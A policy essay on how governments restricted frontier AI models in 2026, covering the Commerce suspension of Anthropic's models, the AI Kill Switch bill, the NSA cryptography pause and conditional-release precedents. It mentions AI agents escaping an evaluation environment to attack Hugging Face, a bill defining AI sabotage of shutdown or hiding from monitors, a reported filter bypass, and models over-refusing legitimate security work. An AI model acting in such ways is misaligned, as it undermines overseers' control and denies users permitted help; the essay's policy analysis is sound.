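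Technical talks began within days of the order but had stalled by June 16. On June 26, Lutnick let organizations on an approved list use Mythos 5 without a license, and extended this to their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The list covered more than 100 American institutions, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable remained restricted. Mythos 5 was the less protected model, but it came back first because the government could choose its users.

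Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, but the filter also stops more harmless programming requests. Anthropic writes that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that the administration had treated as inadequate.

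Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. In return, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also publicly promised government testers early access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power.

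Only the new filter dealt with Amazon's finding, while most of the commitments concerned future models. Ten days before the suspension order, President Trump had signed an executive order making testing before release voluntary. Whether or not Lutnick intended it, the suspension gave the government bargaining power to obtain cooperation it could not otherwise require.

### Where the order fell short

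The strongest point in the order's favor is its speed. If the bypass had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, the government would have closed it off within five hours of sending the letter, faster than an ordinary lawsuit or an EU evaluation could have. The suspension was also shorter than Italy's four-week restriction on ChatGPT. A credible report from a major technology company is a reasonable basis for a short suspension while someone checks it.

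The suspension's scope is harder to defend. The concern was about cyberattacks, but Fable's users also lost help with everything else. The government could have asked Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 for a few weeks. A license requirement was poorly suited to such a narrow restriction because it applies to transfers of a model and not to particular functions.

Lutnick also gave little justification. In his letter, he cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but did not explain how Fable created it. Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence by the time the company shut the models down. A company that does not know what the government has found cannot easily correct a mistake or fix the right flaw.

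Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He credited CAISI with that kind of assessment and said no review by other agencies was necessary. The government had tested Fable before its release, and it may have known a great deal about what Mythos could do. But hardly anyone disputed that Mythos was a powerful hacking tool. The dispute was about Fable's filters, and Lutnick acted one day after Jassy's call.

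Commerce could have acted just as quickly and avoided most of these problems. Lutnick could have limited the order to fourteen days, the limit on federal restraining orders, given Anthropic the evidence in writing and told CAISI to spend the two weeks looking for a wider bypass. The order would have ended if CAISI found none and Anthropic had blocked the known one, so Anthropic would have known on the first night what it had to do.

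### The Lieu and Moran bill

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was one of the four members who had written to Lutnick. On July 23, he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to give the government a shutdown power designed for AI. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office complains that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. The office also cites the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill's draft is dated July 13, before that breach became public, as Virtualization Review noted in *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

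The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to maintain the ability to stop a model, cut off particular users or shut the whole system down. This requirement covers systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to use those abilities after a "covered incident".

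Four kinds of incident are covered. In the first, a system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut down. In the second, it hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. In the third, it behaves in a way nobody intended and kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The fourth is loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Events during red-teaming or other structured testing do not count.

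| | Commerce order of June 12 | Lieu and Moran bill |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models | A covered incident that has already occurred |
| Scope | All access by foreign nationals | Action proportionate to the incident, up to a shutdown |
| Notice | 90 minutes' warning, by Anthropic's account | None required |
| Reasons | A general risk, without specific facts | A report to Congress, with no deadline |
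| Evidence | Unpublished | Developer must preserve the model's weights and operating data |
| Exit condition | None stated | None stated |
| Maximum duration | None | None |

A developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The developer could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. The bill offers a clearer route to court than export law does, but it sets no deadline for the court.

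After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, a developer could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order and up to $2 million for other violations. Ignoring an order for eighteen days would cost at most $360 million. That would ruin a small company, but investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take the developer to court, and disobeying a judge's order would be riskier.

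The U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on July 23. On August 6, Lieu was still urging Congress to pass it before the end of the year, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). If it does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

### Whether the bill would have worked in June

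The bill probably would not have authorized the June suspension, because the Secretary could issue an order only after deciding that an incident "has occurred". Amazon's researchers found the bypass while testing Fable, and no one has reported an attack that used it. Tricking a model into helping with an attack is also a different problem from a model pursuing a goal of its own. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act on "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". That phrase fits the bill's guidance on which technical abilities to require, but not its condition for issuing an order.

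The attack on Hugging Face is a closer case. It began during an internal evaluation, so OpenAI could argue that it fell under the exception for structured testing. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The EU's exemption for research and testing has a similar problem. Adding a sentence that ends the exception when a system affects outside computers would fix it.

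The trigger is too broad in other respects. The definition of loss of control includes a system that disobeys its operator in a "high-stakes context", and it sets no minimum level of harm. A hospital's AI assistant that ignored an instruction and rescheduled the wrong appointment might qualify. The requirement that action be proportionate should prevent a shutdown over something so small, but the Secretary would first decide what is proportionate, and a court would review that decision later.

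The most surprising omission from Lieu's July bill is any criteria for lifting restrictions, since Lieu had asked Lutnick in June what criteria he would use to lift the existing ones.

### Arguments for and against a shutdown power

Supporters can point out that the government used a shutdown power in June without a statute written for the purpose. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know the export bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models. On this view, Congress can only choose between a power with defined limits and one that officials improvise. Even Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process, and Amodei had argued for such a power days before the letter arrived. CEPA, a think tank, criticizes the June order but accepts that voluntary frameworks may need coercive tools to back them up.

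That argument is weaker than it looks, because the bill would not repeal the export powers. An administration that did not want to meet the new law's conditions could send another "is informed" letter instead. To replace improvisation with a defined process, Congress would also have to bar or limit the use of export controls on access to models.

The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that every AI model, like all software, will have vulnerabilities that need patching, and that a government should not be able to switch models off whenever a vulnerability appears. This is a good argument against the June order but a weaker one against the bill, which requires an actual incident. A middle course would allow a short order before any harm occurs if an independent laboratory confirmed that a bypass gave attackers substantially more help than existing tools did. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft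 and Google are drafting a common scale for bypasses that includes this measure, which would be more precise than "credible risk".

Political abuse is the more serious worry. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Sacks denied any connection. Nobody outside the government can check that denial while the evidence remains secret, and the bill would not do enough to help. It requires the Homeland Security Secretary to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but all three serve the same president, and the first appeal goes to the official who issued the order.

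A shutdown power can also influence companies that never receive an order. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners at the government's request. People who want slower releases may welcome this caution, but the government issued no formal order that OpenAI could challenge and published no reasons for its request.

Shutdowns also hurt defenders: organizations that had used Mythos to find flaws in their own software lost it for two weeks, while attackers could still use other models. Some European lawmakers took the episode as proof that the EU needs AI systems that Washington cannot switch off. The bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but not when issuing an order, when a hospital or power company would most need the Secretary to consider it.

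The bill's first part, which requires a company to be able to stop its own model, is much easier to support. It doesn't restrict what the model does, and the ability to stop a model is useful whoever decides to use it. Congress could pass that requirement now and keep working on the conditions for government orders.

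## Acting while government agencies disagree

In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models without needing any other agency's agreement. But several agencies share responsibility for many risks, and they can reach opposite decisions from the same evidence.

### Why the same evidence leads to different decisions

Agencies can accept the same results and still recommend different orders, because legislatures give them different duties. In the hospital case, a cybersecurity agency would use the laboratory's results to judge whether attackers could break in, while a health ministry would want to know whether technicians could do their work without the tool.

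Agencies also differ in which mistakes they are willing to risk. By Posner's formula for injunctions, an agency that considers missing a real danger four times as bad as imposing a needless restriction should act when the probability of danger is above 20%, and one that considers it 99 times as bad should act above 1%. If tests put the probability at 5%, the two will disagree, and more testing will lead them to agree only if it moves the estimate below 1% or above 20%. They may still agree on a milder measure, as two agencies with different estimates did in the earlier example.

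Secrecy makes it harder to tell why agencies disagree. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign government is already exploiting a flaw but be unable to say so. Other agencies then can't tell whether it has better evidence or is only more cautious. The simplest remedy is to let a few staff with security clearances from the other agencies read the evidence.

Finally, agencies have overlapping but different powers. An agency tends to use its own powers, at a cost to the companies it regulates, even when another agency could fix the problem more cheaply.

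### Four ways to proceed

The quickest option is for one agency to act alone, as Commerce did. The agency needs nobody's consent, but it may control only part of the problem, and it has little reason to consider the burdens on people outside its remit.

A law can instead name a lead agency in advance. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base drafts the decision, and the other countries' authorities have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, a board of all the authorities settles the dispute. Ireland proposed to fine WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million for telling users too little about their data, and several other authorities objected. After the board told Ireland to reconsider, it raised the fine to €225 million in September 2021, almost three years after the investigation began. The procedure lets every authority object and still produces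 one decision, but it is far too slow for an emergency.

A higher office, such as a president's or prime minister's, can weigh interests that neither agency is legally allowed to consider. But it usually knows less about the technical question than either agency, and it may decide for political reasons. It may also lack the legal power to overrule an independent regulator.

Companies can also agree to temporary limits while the agencies disagree. The limits can then take effect without settling which agency has authority, and engineers can help make them narrow. But a company may refuse or withdraw, and competitors that didn't sign aren't bound. An informal agreement may also leave no order for a court to review.

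American officials tried all four between 2020 and 2023, in a dispute over whether new mobile phone signals would endanger aircraft.

### 5G signals and aircraft altimeters

A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, using frequencies between 4.2 and 4.4 gigahertz. Pilots and automatic systems depend on it when landing in poor visibility. In February 2020, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the lead agency for commercial use of the airwaves, opened the range from 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz to 5G phone networks. It concluded that the 0.22-gigahertz gap and limits on signal strength would protect the altimeters.

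RTCA, an aviation standards organization, disagreed, reporting in October 2020 a major risk of harmful interference on all types of civil aircraft. The wireless industry called the study's assumptions unrealistic and said that nearly 40 countries already used similar frequencies without trouble. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replied that conditions abroad were different. It said that even the reduced power American companies later offered was 2.5 times the French level, and that French buffer zones protected the last 96 seconds of a flight, compared with 20 seconds for the American ones.

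The FAA had reason to fear wrong altimeter readings. In 2009, a faulty altimeter on a Turkish Airlines plane approaching Amsterdam led the automatic throttle to cut engine power. The plane crashed, killing nine people. Phone signals were not involved.

In December 2020, the Transportation Department and the FAA wrote to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department office that represents the executive branch on such matters, to ask that the FCC's auction of the frequencies be postponed. The NTIA did not pass the letter on to the FCC. The auction raised about $81 billion, of which Verizon bid $45.5 billion and AT&T $23.4 billion. From then on, any new limit would take away something the companies had paid for.

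The two companies planned to switch on the signals on December 5, 2021. In early November, they agreed to wait until January 5, and later that month they offered to run the network at reduced power for six months, with stricter limits near airports. The FAA did not think this was enough. It had no authority over phone towers, so on December 7 it instead prohibited aircraft from making landings that relied on altimeters wherever it gave notice of possible 5G interference.

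On December 31, Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg and the FAA's head asked the companies to wait up to two more weeks. The companies refused on January 2 but agreed a day later, after the White House became involved. In return, the department and the FAA promised not to seek further delays unless unforeseen safety problems came up. Airlines then warned of mass cancellations, and on January 18 the companies agreed to keep some towers near runways switched off. President Biden said that more than 90% of the planned towers could still go ahead. The network started the next day, but several foreign airlines, including Emirates, still canceled flights to the United States.

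### The evidence that ended the dispute, and who paid

The FAA eased its restrictions quickly once it had better data. Phone companies told it exactly where their transmitters were and how strong the signals would be, and manufacturers supplied test results for particular altimeters. On January 16, the FAA cleared an estimated 45% of the American commercial fleet to land in low visibility at many of the affected airports. The figure rose to 62% by launch day, 78% a day later and about 90% by the end of the month. Getting the data required no scientific breakthrough, and the agencies could have asked for most of it before the auction if either had been responsible for collecting it.

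Later measurements suggested that both agencies had been partly right. In October 2022, NTIA's laboratory reported that 5G transmitters put very little energy into the altimeters' own frequencies, as the FCC had expected. But some older altimeters picked up strong signals from outside those frequencies, as the FAA had feared. By early 2023, the FAA had received more than 420 reports of altimeter faults near 5G transmitters. It attributed most of them to other causes but couldn't rule out 5G in about 100.

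Once the agencies understood this, the remaining question was mostly whether it was fairer for phone companies to keep their signals weak enough for poor altimeters or for airlines to fix the altimeters. In June 2022, the phone companies agreed to keep some limits on their signals until July 2023. Airlines were to use the time to fit filters or new altimeters, starting with the most vulnerable regional aircraft. From July 1, 2023, airliners without the upgrade could not land in low visibility. Delta still had about 190 unmodified planes that day, but there was little disruption. The phone companies promised to keep looser limits near 188 airports until 2028.

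Airlines paid for the new equipment. In January 2023, the FAA estimated that 820 aircraft still needed filters and 180 needed new altimeters, at a total cost of $26 million. The airlines' trade association, IATA, put the cost of the upgrades at $638 million. Phone companies lost weeks of service and then ran weaker networks than their licenses allowed, and passengers on canceled flights lost time. The Treasury collected the auction money, and even IATA's figure is less than 1% of what the auction raised. If the agencies had agreed on the problem before the auction, bidders would have known the limits on what they were buying, and the government could easily have paid for the upgrades out of the proceeds.

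The companies' temporary limits worked well because they gave everyone time to produce the missing evidence, and because the later limits were tied to a schedule of repairs. They worked less well as a substitute for a decision. No one below the White House could make the FCC and the FAA agree, so the companies made both of their January 2022 agreements within two days of a planned launch.

### The request to pause cryptography research

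In the 5G dispute, the public could read the FAA's orders and learn most of the companies' terms, but a more recent set of temporary limits is almost entirely secret. On December 3, 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Only a small team that coordinates with the agency was to do any further work, according to Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

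The companies had alarmed officials by reporting faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. Google had reported similar, though lesser, progress.

VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies complied and paused. But a Reuters story, published in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites two anonymous sources who say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all did. Google reportedly brought its research almost to a standstill in November, and one source said that Anthropic had been holding off since October.

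On November 30, Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new standards meant to resist quantum computers. The government's warnings two days later were about separate, unpublished findings.

| | Published lattice results | Undisclosed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Affects | Some lattice systems, through a theoretical quantum attack | Some cryptography now in use |
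| Public details | Research papers | No algorithms named, no methods released |
| Immediate threat | No | No, according to the companies and both governments |

The published attack would need quantum computers of "astronomical proportions" to threaten today's systems, according to *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards on the existing timetable, according to *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026).

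Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said the undisclosed findings were new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research, but would not say which algorithms they affected or whether an attack would need a quantum computer. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC learned of the findings from its American partner through classified channels.

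### Different advice without a visible dispute

The agencies involved have given different advice, but their differences don't amount to another fight like the one over 5G. On December 2, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. The same day, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), it joined two other federal cybersecurity bodies in saying that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On December 3, NIST (2026), the agency that sets civilian cryptography standards, said that it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in the new standards, and it urged organizations to move to them faster. Britain kept its timetable, which calls for the highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030.

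These statements are compatible. The NSA was mainly addressing people who run classified and military networks, and it warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. A state secret may still matter in ten years, while most of what a shop sends over the internet will not, so the same finding can justify protecting state secrets sooner. The British prime minister's office said it agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

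NIST's expression of confidence appears to concern only the lattice results (Soghoian 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*), so it also shouldn't be read as a verdict on the secret findings. NIST said separately that it was reviewing how long the older standards would remain adequate. Agencies may have argued in private, but no public statement shows that any of them opposed the NSA's request.

### What the companies accepted

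In a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They planned to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

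The statement defends testing models' cryptographic abilities before release, on the grounds that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. It does not announce a pause. This defense is consistent with a pause on research meant to find new attacks, but outsiders can't tell where the companies draw the line between such research and a safety test.

According to Reuters' sources, the NSA has also proposed longer-term measures. Under these, people in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency might see significant findings first, and companies might have to limit what customers can do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Altman publicly supported the government's role, calling encryption "a little bit of special case".

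### Whether slowing the research makes sense

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award for work on the field's foundations, argues that governments should separate caution about disclosing discoveries from slowing discovery itself. She supports coordination with security agencies and giving them time to prepare defenses. But people trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and nobody can assume that new mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If American companies stop looking, an adversary may find the same weakness first. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which she discloses.)

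This is a strong argument against a long pause. The weaknesses existed before anyone found them, and officials could warn the public in December only because researchers had looked. The argument is less persuasive against a short pause, because a spy can steal an attack that a company has worked out, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared theft by China. Stopping for a few weeks to secure the computers that hold the results would reduce that risk without giving rivals much of a head start.

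The length of the pause therefore matters a great deal, but no public account gives an end date or a condition for ending it. The obvious condition would be that organizations have finished moving to the new standards, which could take years. A June 2026 executive order gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. Almost nobody could justify stopping defensive research for nine years on the basis of a private request.

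The NSA both protects American systems and spies on foreign ones, which is another reason for a clear limit. A flaw that endangers American banks may also let the agency read foreign messages, so if it had the right to see findings first, it could keep the flaw secret and use it. Soghoian argues that the government's existing process for deciding whether to disclose flaws favors secrecy, and that NIST should speak for the government on these matters. A sensible compromise would let NIST and a few outside cryptographers with clearances see each finding when the NSA does. The NSA could also publish the length of the pause and the conditions for ending it without naming any algorithm.

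## Allowing use on conditions while missing data are produced

A pause like the one the NSA requested also slows the work that would show how serious the danger is. American regulators of chemicals and medicines often grant conditional permission instead, letting a company start using a product within set limits while somebody collects the missing evidence. In 2026, AI companies and the US government began to release some of the most capable models in a similar way.

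### Orders on new chemicals

A company that plans to make a chemical new to the American market must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days in advance. Until 2016, the company could go ahead if the agency did nothing in that time. Congress then amended the Toxic Substances Control Act so that the EPA must make a finding on every notice.

Two of the possible findings concern gaps in the evidence, according to the text of the law published by GovInfo. EPA may find that the available information is "insufficient to permit a reasoned evaluation" of the chemical's effects, or that, without sufficient information, the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk". Either finding requires EPA to issue an order under section 5(e) of the act. This standard is much easier to meet than the requirement to prove unreasonable risk, which Sachs criticized in the rules for chemicals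 already in use.

The order must restrict the chemical as far as necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk, and EPA may not consider costs when it sets the limits. The company can start production "while any required information is being developed" (the 2016 amendments, quoted by CustomsMobile), but only if it complies with the order. Typical conditions are protective gloves, a ban on releases into rivers, or a cap on the total amount the company may make before it submits a particular test. The cap keeps exposure from growing much before the test is submitted, and it gives a company that wants to sell more a reason to finish the test quickly.

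A section 5(e) order binds only the company that sent the notice. Once that company starts production, competitors could make the same chemical without limits. EPA therefore usually follows the order with a "significant new use rule", which requires any other company to notify EPA at least 90 days before making or using the chemical outside the same limits. EPA then reviews the plan.

For a few years, EPA often issued new use rules instead of orders. The Environmental Defense Fund (2020), an advocacy group, argued that this was illegal and led to a sharp increase in approvals without conditions. It also rightly pointed out that these rules require only a notice, so nobody has to run the missing tests. EPA dropped the practice in 2021.

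### GenX from notice to outcome

In 2008, DuPont notified EPA of two chemicals, now known as GenX, that it wanted to use to make nonstick coatings. They would replace PFOA, which persists in the environment and in people's blood. EPA found that GenX might present an unreasonable risk, partly because it resembled PFOA. In January 2009, EPA issued an order allowing DuPont to go ahead if the company captured or destroyed 99% of the GenX that would otherwise escape into air and water. DuPont also had to run toxicity tests, including a two-year cancer study in rats.

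The tests showed liver damage in rodents and tumors in rats, and EPA relied on DuPont's studies when it published its own assessment in 2021.

The limit on releases did much less. In 2016, the environmental engineer Mei Sun and colleagues reported an average of 631 parts per trillion of GenX in river water that supplied Wilmington, North Carolina, downstream of the plant. Chemours, which DuPont had spun off to run the plant, said that the GenX came from a different production line, which had been releasing it as a byproduct since about 1980. EPA's order set strict conditions on the new use but did not cover byproducts, so the older source went on polluting the river.

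In 2024, fifteen years after the order, EPA set a limit of 10 parts per trillion in drinking water. A year later, it announced that it planned to withdraw the limit. So an order can produce good evidence without leading to a timely final decision.

Section 5 also works poorly once a product is in use. EPA's *Actions under TSCA Section 5* lists orders to stop the manufacture of PFAS, the family that includes PFOA and GenX, in plastic containers. EPA issued them in December 2023 to Inhance, which treats containers with fluorine. A federal appeals court overturned the orders three months later because the process, which Inhance had used since 1983, was not a new use.

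### Pesticides sold while studies were overdue

American pesticide law has a similar system called conditional registration. The EPA may allow a pesticide with a new active ingredient onto the market when the company has not had enough time to produce some of the required data. According to AgroPages' *U.S. EPA Updated Conditional Pesticide Registration Web Page*, the agency must first determine that using the pesticide would not significantly increase the risk of unreasonable harm while the data are being produced. It must also find that the use is in the public interest.

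The insecticide clothianidin shows how the conditions can fail. EPA registered it in 2003 on the condition that its maker, Bayer, submit a field study of its long-term effects on honeybees by December 2004. EPA gave Bayer more time, and the company delivered the study in 2007. EPA first accepted the study, but in 2010 the agency's own scientists concluded that it had too many flaws to meet the requirement. Clothianidin had stayed on sale throughout, and by then farmers were planting corn treated with it across the United States.

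In 2013, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to find out how common such cases were but could not. GAO's *Pesticides* (2013) reports that even the number of conditional registrations was unclear. EPA's database did not let officials change a pesticide's status after its maker had supplied all the required data, so completed cases still looked open. Staff had also labeled some registrations "conditional" that did not meet the legal definition. According to the Center for Biological Diversity, an advocacy group, EPA's figures put 69% of more than 16,000 pesticides, or about 11,000 products, in this category. It was unclear how many of these had data outstanding.

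GAO also found that EPA had no reliable system for checking whether companies submitted their data on time. This was a more serious failure than the inflated count, because an agency can't act on a late study if it doesn't know the study is late.

EPA admitted mistakes in labeling but defended the program in a letter that July, according to AgroPages' *US GAO questioned US EPA pesticide approvals*. It then published a table of conditionally registered ingredients that showed which studies each company owed and when they were due. EPA's *Conditional Registration* (2014) describes how the agency carried out GAO's recommendations, including a uniform method for recording when data arrived and when staff reviewed them. The software improved more slowly, and EPA's *Implementing the Pesticide Registration Improvement Act* (2014) reports an office-wide process for tracking submissions but no budget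 or completion date for the later upgrades.

Better tracking of overdue studies does not help when the regulator never required the relevant study. DuPont withdrew the herbicide Imprelis in 2011 after it killed evergreen trees. The Center for Biological Diversity says EPA had never required an analysis of the herbicide's effects on trees.

NRDC, another advocacy group, wanted EPA to cancel every conditional registration that lacked toxicity data and to grant new ones only in a pressing public health crisis (*Yes, EPA Pesticide Loophole is a Mess*). It cited nanosilver, which stops clothes from smelling, as a pesticide with a trivial benefit. Limiting new conditional registrations to crises is too strict, since a new pesticide may replace a more dangerous one. But NRDC is right that missed deadlines should have consequences. If a registration lapsed when a study was overdue, the company would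 have to ask for more time and explain why, and EPA would notice the delay without needing a better database.

### Medicines that "may be effective"

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a medicine only on substantial evidence that it works, usually from controlled trials. In a declared emergency, it can issue an emergency use authorization on less evidence if the disease is serious or life-threatening and no adequate, approved alternative is available. The FDA must also find it reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.

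The authorization comes with conditions, such as fact sheets for patients and reports of side effects. The FDA must review it periodically and may change or revoke it if the product no longer meets the standard. It also ends when the government ends the emergency declaration it is based on.

On March 28, 2020, the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, and the related drug chloroquine for COVID-19. The evidence was mainly laboratory experiments and reports on small numbers of patients. Doctors could give the drugs only from the national stockpile, and only to hospital patients who weighed at least 50 kilograms and could not join a clinical trial.

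Better evidence came from Britain's RECOVERY trial, which randomly assigned hospital patients to treatments. On June 5, its investigators announced that 25.7% of 1,542 patients on hydroxychloroquine had died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of 3,132 who received usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but the result ruled out a large benefit. The FDA, which had also received reports of dangerous heart rhythms, revoked the authorization on June 15, after 79 days.

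The process for ending the authorization worked as Congress intended, but the evidence came from outside the program. American hospitals had to report serious side effects, yet a doctor whose patient died could not tell whether the patient would have lived without the drug. Only a comparison group could show that, and the authorization did not require one. Without a large trial already running in British hospitals, the FDA might have waited months longer for an answer.

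The authorization's narrow scope also had limited effect, because hydroxychloroquine was already an approved drug and doctors could prescribe it to anyone. Prescriptions rose sharply that March, and some people who took it for lupus struggled to get their usual supply.

An authorization can also lead to approval. The FDA authorized remdesivir, an antiviral drug, on May 1, 2020, after a randomized trial found that it shortened recovery. The agency gave the drug full approval that October.

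### One Anthropic model with two sets of conditions

No law requires Anthropic to release its models conditionally, so the company has mostly set the conditions itself. In April 2026, it gave Mythos Preview only to organizations that defend important software. Anthropic wrote on its page about expanding that program that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards", which it believed no developer had yet built. About a week after the expansion, it released Fable 5 to everyone and described its safeguards as "robust enough".

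Anthropic may have finished the safeguards that week, but it had not said in advance what test they had to pass, so outsiders could not check whether they met the condition. It published some evidence with the release. Outside testers who were offered rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal bypass and found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. Within days, Amazon's researchers found the narrower bypass that led to the June order.

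Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with more filters. The filters cover hacking, biology, chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. When they block a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, which Anthropic says happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic keeps records of all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days so that it can look for misuse spread across many requests.

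Anthropic has since relaxed the conditions in steps. Users can now have Fable 5.1 find flaws in software, but still can't have it write code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* projects that programmers using the company's coding tool will see about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filters. The company cites both more precise filters and tests that found no critical bypass. As with a production cap on a chemical, the permitted use expands as evidence comes in, but here the company also decides when the evidence is good enough.

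Access to the less restricted models has widened more slowly. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has offered security professionals three levels of access since October 2026. Applicants must prove who they are, describe their work and meet security requirements that rise with each level. Individuals can apply only for the lowest level, and the US government helps review every new organization at the highest. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

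Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* makes the same 30-day retention period the default, but some customers in the program can for now keep existing agreements that Anthropic stores nothing. Anthropic is building a system to run automated checks on records held by the customer. Until it is ready, the company has less to investigate if one of those customers misuses a model with fewer safeguards.

### GPT-5.6 and the thirteen-day preview

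While the Trump administration was working out how to test new models, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

The preview began on June 26 with around 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman told employees the government was approving access customer by customer. According to Fortune, OpenAI publicly described the arrangement as voluntary and said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. The difference matters because a company can't appeal a decision without knowing who made it.

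OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes filters that checked answers while the model was writing them. In riskier cases, the system could pause while a larger model read the conversation, then withhold the answer if it broke the rules. Flagged activity could also lead to a review of a customer's other conversations, since a single request from a criminal may look just like one from a security researcher.

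In OpenAI's tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave that as one reason for a phased release. OpenAI wanted to use the preview to learn whether the safeguards prevented misuse and whether honest users could still do their work.

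The Commerce Department's CAISI tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, OpenAI announced that everyone would get access two days later. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026). Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration (*OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

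Thirteen days is a tolerable delay if the testers learned something useful. But in its announcement, OpenAI promised wider access in "the coming weeks" without naming a result that would end or extend the preview. EPA's orders on chemicals are better in this respect, because the company knows which study it must provide.

A month after the general release, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to help defenders develop and check attacks. Many defenders had complained that standard models refused their requests. *OpenAI Introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber Security Model* reports that, in OpenAI's test, the new version answered 95% of sensitive security requests, compared with 1.5% for the standard model with its safeguards on.

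| | Who may use it | What the company monitors | What widens access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable | Anyone | Requests on risky subjects; 30 days of records by default | More precise filters and failed attempts to bypass them |
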